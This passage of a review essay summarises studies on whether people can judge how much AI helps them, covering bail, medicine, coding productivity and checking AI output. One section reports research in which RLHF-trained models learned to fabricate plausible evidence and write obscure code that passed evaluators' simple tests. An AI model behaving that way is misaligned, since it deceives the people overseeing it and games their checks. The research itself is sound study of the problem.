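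*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with results less favourable to algorithms. The judge received a risk assessment in about half of roughly 1,900 bail hearings, chosen at random. A formula produced the assessment from the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history, and recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. The recommendations changed few decisions. The judge's decisions matched them in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen them and in about 75% when the judge had.

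Randomisation lets researchers measure whether such advice helps, even though they can't observe one of the two kinds of error, imposing bail on people who would have behaved well without it. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 defendants would behave well if released without bail. Nobody knows this number, but it should be about the same in the groups with and without advice. If the judge releases 600 of them when deciding alone and 620 with the advice, 20 fewer people face bail needlessly, whether the true total is 700 or 750. Adding the change in observable errors, meaning releases that went badly, gives the total effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate.

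The formula never decided any group of defendants' cases by itself, so the data give only a range of possible answers for how it would have done alone. For failures to appear and for violent crime, the whole range was worse than the judge's results. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, also did worse than the judge when it made the decisions.

These results don't directly contradict the New York study. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on a very large set of cases and compared it with judges at the same jailing rate. The Wisconsin formula is a short checklist with a threshold set by policy, and it recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. Most people don't reoffend before trial, so a harsh rule will demand bail needlessly in many cases even if it ranks defendants well. Any performance gap between an algorithm and a judge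 therefore depends on which formula, threshold and judge are being compared.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examined bail cases in which judges overrode an algorithm. In these cases, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. Judges in both groups presumably think they have good reasons for their overrides, but they can't tell which group they are in unless someone compiles the outcomes.

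Even where better predictions exist, courts have not gained much from them so far. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the literature in *Man and Machine* and conclude that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### What people do when they see the score

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which seeing a good algorithm outperform human judgment largely failed to make people rely on it more.

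In most of the studies, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict real former applicants' percentile ranks among their classmates. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same details. Before the main task, some people saw 15 rounds of results for their own predictions, some for the model's, some for both and some for neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

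The correlation between the model's predictions and the real outcomes was 0.53, compared with 0.16 for people's predictions. In a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Participants who saw both sets of results were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. Among only those who had seen the model do better, this effect was clear in three of four studies and too weak to be sure of in the fourth.

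People lost confidence in the model after seeing it make fairly small mistakes, but mostly stayed confident in themselves after seeing their own larger ones. Many participants ended up about equally confident in both, and most of those chose the human. Vanity doesn't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions.

These participants had a baseline, frequent feedback and a financial reason to interpret it correctly, which is more than most professionals have. The stakes were small, though. In the first study, the model would have earned them only 40 cents more on average, and 15 rounds is a small sample for detecting a modest advantage. That doesn't explain the results of the airline task, where the gap was large.

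Logg and colleagues found something that looks like the opposite. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and only a pound too low. Some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from past participants. (Both were true, as averaging is a very simple algorithm.) The researchers measured how far people moved:

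weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Participants gave an average weight of 0.45 to the algorithm's advice and 0.30 to the people's advice. Someone whose first estimate was 143 pounds would have moved to 152 after the algorithm's advice and to 149 after the people's. Participants showed the same preference when predicting song rankings and romantic attraction. Academic researchers asked to guess the result of the attraction study predicted the reverse.

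The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose faith in an algorithm after they see it err, but participants who hadn't seen it perform chose it more often than their own judgment. Logg and colleagues didn't show participants any errors. They also compared an algorithm with another adviser, and people discount almost any adviser relative to their own judgment. When participants could choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

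Even the people who "appreciated" the algorithm relied on it too little. They gave its advice a weight of 0.45, but the advice averaged 415 guesses and should have counted for far more than one person's guess. National security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, even though they make forecasts regularly, and this made them less accurate.

A later meta-analysis covered 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), people tend to prefer AI when they see it as more capable than humans and don't think the decision needs to account for their individual circumstances. Otherwise, they prefer a human. For example, patients often want a human doctor to check for skin cancer even when an AI system is more accurate. In this account, people's preferences depend on how capable they think the system is,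 and the studies of clinicians and judges give little reason to expect those perceptions to match its recorded performance.

### People and AI together

Most organisations give a system's output to a person, who makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation.

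| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Results varied widely. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

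It is much easier to notice that an AI's advice helps people than that the AI would do better without them. If a review site gives its moderators the AI's advice, their accuracy rises from 55% to 69%, and comparing their accuracy before and after will show that the AI was worth buying. But the AI is four points more accurate on its own, which the site won't discover unless someone also scores it without the moderators. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, although both are often suggested as ways to help them judge when to defer.

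The average comes mostly from tasks in which people choose between fixed options. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), but with too few results to rule out chance. The experiments are also artificial and predate today's models. A company may have good reasons other than accuracy to keep a person in charge, such as legal responsibility or the chance to catch a rare disaster.

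Trials with doctors have found a similar pattern, at least with written cases. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

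A second trial by largely the same team, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. This time, using the model raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about what the model scored alone. In both trials, expert panels marked the answers, though patients' recovery would be a better standard. Both trials also gave the model a clear written summary of the case, which a doctor in a clinic would have to write first.

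Breast screening offers real outcomes on a large scale. A Swedish trial that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI system decided whether one or two should read it and marked suspicious areas. The AI-supported radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% fewer readings. The radiologists in the standard group had no way of knowing that they were finding fewer cancers. An extra 1.4 per 1,000 is far too few for anyone to miss from memory, and only the second group of women made the difference visible. (Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, which is a standing concern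 with any more sensitive screening.)

The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists raised or lowered the AI's accuracy.

### Two gaps that hospital records exposed

People can also overestimate a system for years. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

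In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a commonly used threshold, it raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the disease. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not treated with antibiotics in time.

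Nurses and doctors could hardly have overlooked the false alarms. The missed cases were harder to notice, because a patient without an alert looks like any other patient, and when staff later diagnosed sepsis themselves, nothing prompted them to ask why the model hadn't raised an alert. To find the misses, a hospital would have to go through its sepsis cases and check whether the model had flagged each one. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model to their own patients before using it. That may be right, but a hospital wouldn't have known how badly its model needed tuning unless it had done the same analysis as Wong and colleagues.

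The second case concerns doctors' own skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 6% drop that Bengio and colleagues cite, covers four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. It includes only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool. In the three months before the tool was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth of its original level.

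The 19 doctors could hardly have noticed this drop even from three months of their own work. On average, each performed about 34 unassisted colonoscopies in the later period. They would have found adenomas in nine or ten of those patients at the old rate and in seven or eight at the new rate. Chance alone commonly changes the number by two or three.

There are serious objections to blaming the AI, however. The study compared different patients in two periods, and although it adjusted for age, sex and other factors, it can't have adjusted for everything. The clinics were also much busier after the tool arrived, with nearly 1,400 colonoscopies compared with 795 before, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The most serious objection is that the detection rate with the tool was only 25.3%, lower than before the doctors had it. Unless the tool made them worse even while they were using it,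 something else had probably changed. The doctors were all very experienced, and beginners might be affected more or less.

The study shows that the doctors' unassisted detection fell and that the decline was visible only in pooled records. Finding out whether they had lost skill in the way Bainbridge described would require a trial that randomly assigns some of them to work without AI for months and then tests everyone unaided.

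### Forecasting, and work that leaves no score

Forecasting tournaments avoid most of the difficulties of comparing people and AI systems in courts and hospitals. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, people and AI systems estimate the probability of events, such as whether a law will pass by a certain date. They answer the same questions and submit their estimates before the outcome is known, usually within months. People can check the outcome whatever the forecast was, so the problem of selective labels doesn't arise.

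Such a record can reveal a change that casual use would not. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been similarly small in spring 2026 but was 20 points a year before that. The tie leaves open which side is slightly better, but it rules out a lead as large as the earlier one. Someone who tried a bot in early 2025 and correctly judged it clearly worse than a good forecaster would have been badly wrong a year later if they had kept that opinion.

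Forecasting questions must have answers that someone can verify, and much skilled work, including most legal advice and business strategy, doesn't produce such answers. A therapist can record whether a patient improved, but not whether they would have improved faster with someone else, so a fair comparison needs many patients and random assignment.

Accuracy records can't reveal whether a chat assistant is steering people on political questions, because no later outcome shows which answer was right. Records can show how well people work without a system, but only if they sometimes do so. The Polish clinics had such records because they were running a trial of the tool and had set aside days for their doctors to work without it.

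## Experiments on whether people can tell how much AI helps them

### Sixteen programmers and a coin flip

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared how fast programmers work with and without AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large public software projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code.

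Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers finished 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and they could use AI on 136 of them.

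| Source of the figure | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but on average it had increased that time by 19%.

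The measured effect is a ratio:

effect = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time without AI) − 1

The raw averages give a larger slowdown of 34%. But judging by developers' earlier forecasts, the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and those would be expected to take longer even without AI. Becker and colleagues therefore used a regression that adjusts for each task's forecast length, which brought the estimate down to 19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%.

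The lower end of that interval is close to zero, so the evidence for a slowdown is not very strong. The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger, because even if AI had added only 2% to the time tasks took, those who thought it had saved them 20% would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

The outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', although the experts had a detailed description of the trial and METR offered them money for accuracy. They had some reason for optimism, because earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster, and field studies had found output gains of 14% to 51%. But the experiments used artificial exercises, and the field studies counted things like lines of code, which AI can increase without getting more done. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could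 use AI, so a manager who relied on that measure would have reported a large gain.

The developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they couldn't see how long it would have taken the other way, which made AI's effect hard to judge. A typical developer finished about 15 tasks, which ranged from minutes to hours, and a difference of a fifth is hard to notice when times vary that much. But this alone should have led some developers to guess too high and others too low, with no overall bias in favour of AI. The developers were also fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, so a poor general sense of time doesn't explain the bias either.

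The team's screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They may have noticed that they were typing less, but not how much time the other activities took in total. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for speed. The trial didn't test either explanation.

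The developers were free not to use the AI. If they had reliably recognised the tasks where it didn't help, permission to use it could hardly have slowed them down, unless they were knowingly trading speed for ease. Becker and colleagues list five likely causes of the slowdown: over-optimism about the AI, the developers' deep familiarity with their own code, the size of the projects, unreliable AI output (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions) and unwritten knowledge about each project that the AI didn't use. They examined 21 possible causes, and found unclear evidence on ten and evidence against six. Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain much, since developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as the rest.

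The developers misjudged even the direction of the effect. They overrated AI, so the trial isn't evidence that people underrate it. We also can't infer much from it about whether current tools slow anyone down, because the models are long out of date and the trial tested experts on code they knew intimately, where an assistant had the least to add. But it still shows that people's sense that they are working faster is weak evidence that they are.

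### A comparison group that shrank

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were taking up agents, AI tools that can carry out much of a programming task by themselves. In February, METR (2026) published results from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Allowing AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% for returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% for new ones (interval −15% to +9%), but both intervals include zero.

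METR does not trust these figures, mainly because developers were avoiding work without AI. More of them declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

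Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each, with or without AI. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. AI would cut her total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial because a coin flip could force her to do them by hand, the trial will show no saving from AI. One participant described withholding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR therefore thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates.

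The agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken them.

The refusals are some evidence that the tools now help, since people turned down paid work to avoid doing without them. But many of the developers in the first trial also kept using Cursor, even though AI had been slowing them down. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, partly from talking to participants, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much. Next time it might randomise developers rather than tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from withholding single tasks, but anyone who hates working without AI would have an even stronger reason not to take part.

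### Rating one's own results

People can also misjudge how well they did. Fernandes and colleagues gave logic problems modelled on the American law school admission test to 246 people in one experiment and 452 in another. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports that people with access to a language model in the first experiment scored about 3 points above a reference level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

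Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, which is called the Dunning-Kruger effect. In these experiments, AI weakened or removed this pattern. Koch attributes this to AI making everyone's answers look similarly good, because people judge themselves by their answers. But people often overrate themselves without AI, so the full 4-point overestimate can't be attributed to it. The results also come from a single kind of puzzle.

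*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a newer experiment with 704 people, found errors in the other direction. Participants predicted their scores on a final test, and every group did better than it had predicted. The group without AI beat its prediction by 0.93 points and the group with ordinary AI access by 0.53, where the largest possible error was 6 points in either direction. The differences between groups could be due to chance, even for groups that got feedback meant to improve self-assessment. People were also more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, to about the same degree with and without AI. The two sets of experiments used different tests, which may explain why their results disagree. Together they don't support a general rule that AI makes people overrate themselves.

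How much AI helps can also depend on when someone measures it. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, some of whom practised with a tutor based on GPT-4. Students with a plain version of the tutor did 48% better during practice, but 17% worse than the control group on a later test without it. Like METR's developers, a student who judged the tutor by practice scores would have got the direction of its effect wrong. A version designed to make students reason for themselves did much less damage.

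Another experiment in Koch's review suggests how such impressions form. Participants' confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI system expressed and stayed high after the system was gone. Feedback during the task reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

### Simple tasks against a stopwatch

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short thank-you message.

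In the first study, one group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and chose AI for 33% of tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available on the page, and used it for 47%. The gap was widest on the easier versions of the tasks, where the first group chose AI for 20% and the second used it for 38%. Those who used the chatbot saved no significant time and reported slightly more mental effort.

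One group made the predictions and another did the tasks, so the study can't show that anyone misjudged their own habits. It also counted a single prompt as use, even if someone typed it out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. The chatbot was directly below the answer box, so even people who said they'd rather add two numbers themselves might have used it if they had done the tasks.

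The second study randomly assigned people to work alone or with the chatbot, timed them in secret, and compared the results with a separate group's predictions. The error in the expected saving is

Participants predicted that a task would take them 99.0 seconds alone and 43.3 seconds with AI, a saving of 55.7 seconds. It actually took them 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 seconds with AI, a saving of 7.5 seconds. They therefore overestimated the time AI would save them by about 48 seconds per task.

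Nearly all of the error came from the time with AI. People predicted quite accurately how long they would need alone, but working with the chatbot took twice as long as they expected. Writing the prompt took about 49 seconds and dealing with the response about 38, so the prompt alone used up more time than people had predicted for the whole task. On the easier versions, using AI was ten seconds slower than working alone. (People who expected help from another person instead of an AI predicted a much smaller saving, so this wasn't just optimism about help in general.)

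In the third study, most of the 592 participants first did two tasks either with AI or alone. They could then choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks, which were faster to do alone. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% of those who had started alone, and they were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Habit may explain the choices, and the study followed people for only one session, so it can't show whether they would learn with more experience.

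The chatbot was GPT-4o, now an old model, but a better one would not have reduced the time spent typing. A more serious limitation is that participants had little at stake, because losing half a minute on a survey hardly matters. Yu and colleagues did not test work in which AI saves hours.

### Companies estimating their own gain

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and many organisations use them to try to find out what AI does for them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can overstate value because people take on extra work once AI makes it quick to do. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard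 that would once have taken days, even though the project doesn't need one.

Respondents also estimated that AI was already multiplying the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The respondents and the trial participants were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but no measurement supports the respondents' estimate. METR examined seven people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

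METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, and may have corrected their estimates towards the truth or overcorrected. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Nobody can yet work out a standard for how far to reduce the gains people report in such surveys, because METR knows of only one study that both asked people about their gains and measured them, its own trial with 16 developers. The survey sample is also far from representative, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

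Records of output avoid the problem of memory but bring back the problem of lines of code. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what this implied for research. His simplest model treats a researcher's output as a product of coding and everything else, so if coding took up a share β of the time before AI, and code output grows by a factor M, then

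gain in research output = M^β

If half the time goes to coding, the gain is √8, or about 2.8. That is far less than eight because, in the model, AI does nothing for the other half of the job.

Kwa also considered reasons this estimate might be too high. AI may write longer code for the same function. Data from METR's first trial suggest it is about 1.8 times as long, though this figure is very uncertain, and dividing the estimate by it lowers the gain to roughly 2. Researchers may also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, or spend more time coding because it is now fun. He settled on about 2.5, and noted that colleagues at METR disagree with him.

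Anthropic's own figures differ widely. In a staff survey in March 2026, the median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output. In April the company put the effect of AI on the overall pace of its progress at "well short of" a doubling. Both can be true, since overall progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites an estimate that researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.8. But an outsider who saw only one of Anthropic's figures could believe the gain was almost anything from less than double to eightfold.

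Within two months, Google DeepMind has given different impressions of how much AI helps its research. In October it released its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to a Russian news story, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the lab found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, in an assessment that drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a human contribution. That same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors.

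In late November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The interview included no figure for how much self-improvement contributed, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026).

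Both accounts could be accurate. Google had released another model, Neon, in the meantime, and an executive describing a recovery against competitors will naturally stress different things from those in a safety report. The October finding was also weaker than it sounds. The lab's index of model capability, built from 92 tests, had grown by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in the growth rate was not statistically significant. The data neither established an acceleration nor ruled out a fairly large one.

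DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power. That may be right, but computing power and the use of AI were growing at the same time, and a trend line can't separate their effects. The lab would need comparable teams working without AI for months to do that, and METR had trouble finding individual programmers who would work without AI on a single task.

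## Experiments in which people check the work of AI systems

People who use AI at work seldom find out which of its mistakes they missed. To measure how often people miss mistakes, experimenters ask them to check AI output, then compare their judgments with an answer key. The key may come from experts who had unlimited time or from a large set of automatic tests, or the experimenters may have planted the mistakes themselves. The experimenters count how often checkers approve a wrong answer or reject a right one. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that checkers reject.

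### How training on approval can hide errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people get worse at checking a model's work after RLHF. They used ordinary training methods and compared the same models before and after RLHF, whereas earlier research on misleading AI had mostly used models that researchers deliberately made misleading.

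In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator who could see the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using their own test cases if they wished. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten for the programming task studied computer science or electronic engineering. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

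The reward in training always stood in for human approval. For the reading task, the team tried a task-specific reward based on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one based on users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. There were too few human verdicts on programs to do the same, so the team first watched how evaluators worked and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests from an official set, which contained 34 tests on average.

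| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the models' work more often after training, although the work was barely more correct. After training with the task-specific reward, they caught about 35 of every 100 wrong answers, down from 59 before training and fewer than the 50 or so they would have caught by tossing a coin.

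Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the task and reward, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the untrained one often gave irrelevant or nonsensical quotations, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was plausible. It persuaded one evaluator with fabricated statistics. The programming model learned to write code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the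 official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

None of this requires a model to have any intention of misleading people. A model can gain approval by being right or by looking right:

approval = c × r + (1 − c) × w

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 50%. To raise that rate to 60% through accuracy alone, the model would have to get every answer right. It would also reach 60% if its wrong answers became as convincing as its correct ones, which may be much easier for a small model to learn. If answers that happen to include an official-looking figure or quotation score higher, training makes similar text more likely, whether or not the figure or quotation is real.

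A further experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this explanation. When they rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading task, the models' explanations were often unconvincing because the training did not reward good ones, and many evaluators answered that they were unsure.

The error rates don't apply to current systems. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which few people can read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. The programming reward was also very narrow. The problem was much smaller in the further experiment, which is closer to what happens when a developer rewards a model for passing a full set of tests. But for work without such tests, a developer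 who checks a few examples by eye is in the same position as the evaluators, and could conclude that a model had improved when it had only become more convincing.

### Doctors and wrong advice

In medicine, researchers measure automation bias by giving doctors wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

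Doctors given the flawed AI advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the AI, although they didn't have to.

The trial's report attributes the lower scores to automation bias, but the design doesn't fully support that conclusion because no group worked without AI. A doctor who spotted and ignored all three bad recommendations would still have had less help than a doctor who received six good ones. The 20 hours of training clearly didn't fully protect doctors from bad advice, but the scores can't show how much of the drop came from doctors believing that advice.

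In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists checked the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. They read each scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans included a false alarm that a commercial program had actually produced, rather than one invented by the researchers.

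Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm at the places the AI program falsely flagged. When they saw the false alarms, they were certain in only seven. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 ratings both times. The program still helped the least experienced readers find real aneurysms, raising the share they detected from 69% to 100%, and it saved time for readers at every level.

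Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up on the program's findings even if they doubted them. Someone who accepts a wrong suggestion may therefore have noticed that it is wrong. Many readers also assumed the program would rarely miss an aneurysm and worried little about what it might overlook. The team had chosen the scans to study false alarms, so the results are weak evidence of how readers would cope when the program misses an aneurysm.

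### Does experience protect?

Experience seemed to protect the three most senior radiologists in that study completely, but three is too few to be sure. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found much the same among 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty. The residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and recommended what to do next. When the estimate was wrong, the ten early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3% overall, and from 92% to 48% in cases of cancer. The ten advanced residents stayed at about 90% overall.

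The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience helped much less. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave readers a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

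The tasks may explain some of the difference. The residents read descriptions of the findings, and the false risk estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so an experienced doctor could see that the estimates didn't fit the findings. Advanced residents rated their trust in the wrong estimates at a median of 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, while early-stage residents gave a median of 3. The radiologists in the mammogram study had to interpret images, where people can more easily convince themselves that they see what someone else has reported.

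*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies. In five, experts followed AI advice less often than non-experts, and in five others there was no clear relationship between expertise and following advice. Following advice less often isn't necessarily better, since the advice may be right. Two studies looked specifically at wrong advice and found that experts were less likely to follow it. Similarly, in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy fell by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers when the AI was wrong. However, only two of the 45 reviewed studies took place in real clinical settings. In practice, errors are usually rarer than in these experiments, which probably makes it harder to stay alert to them.

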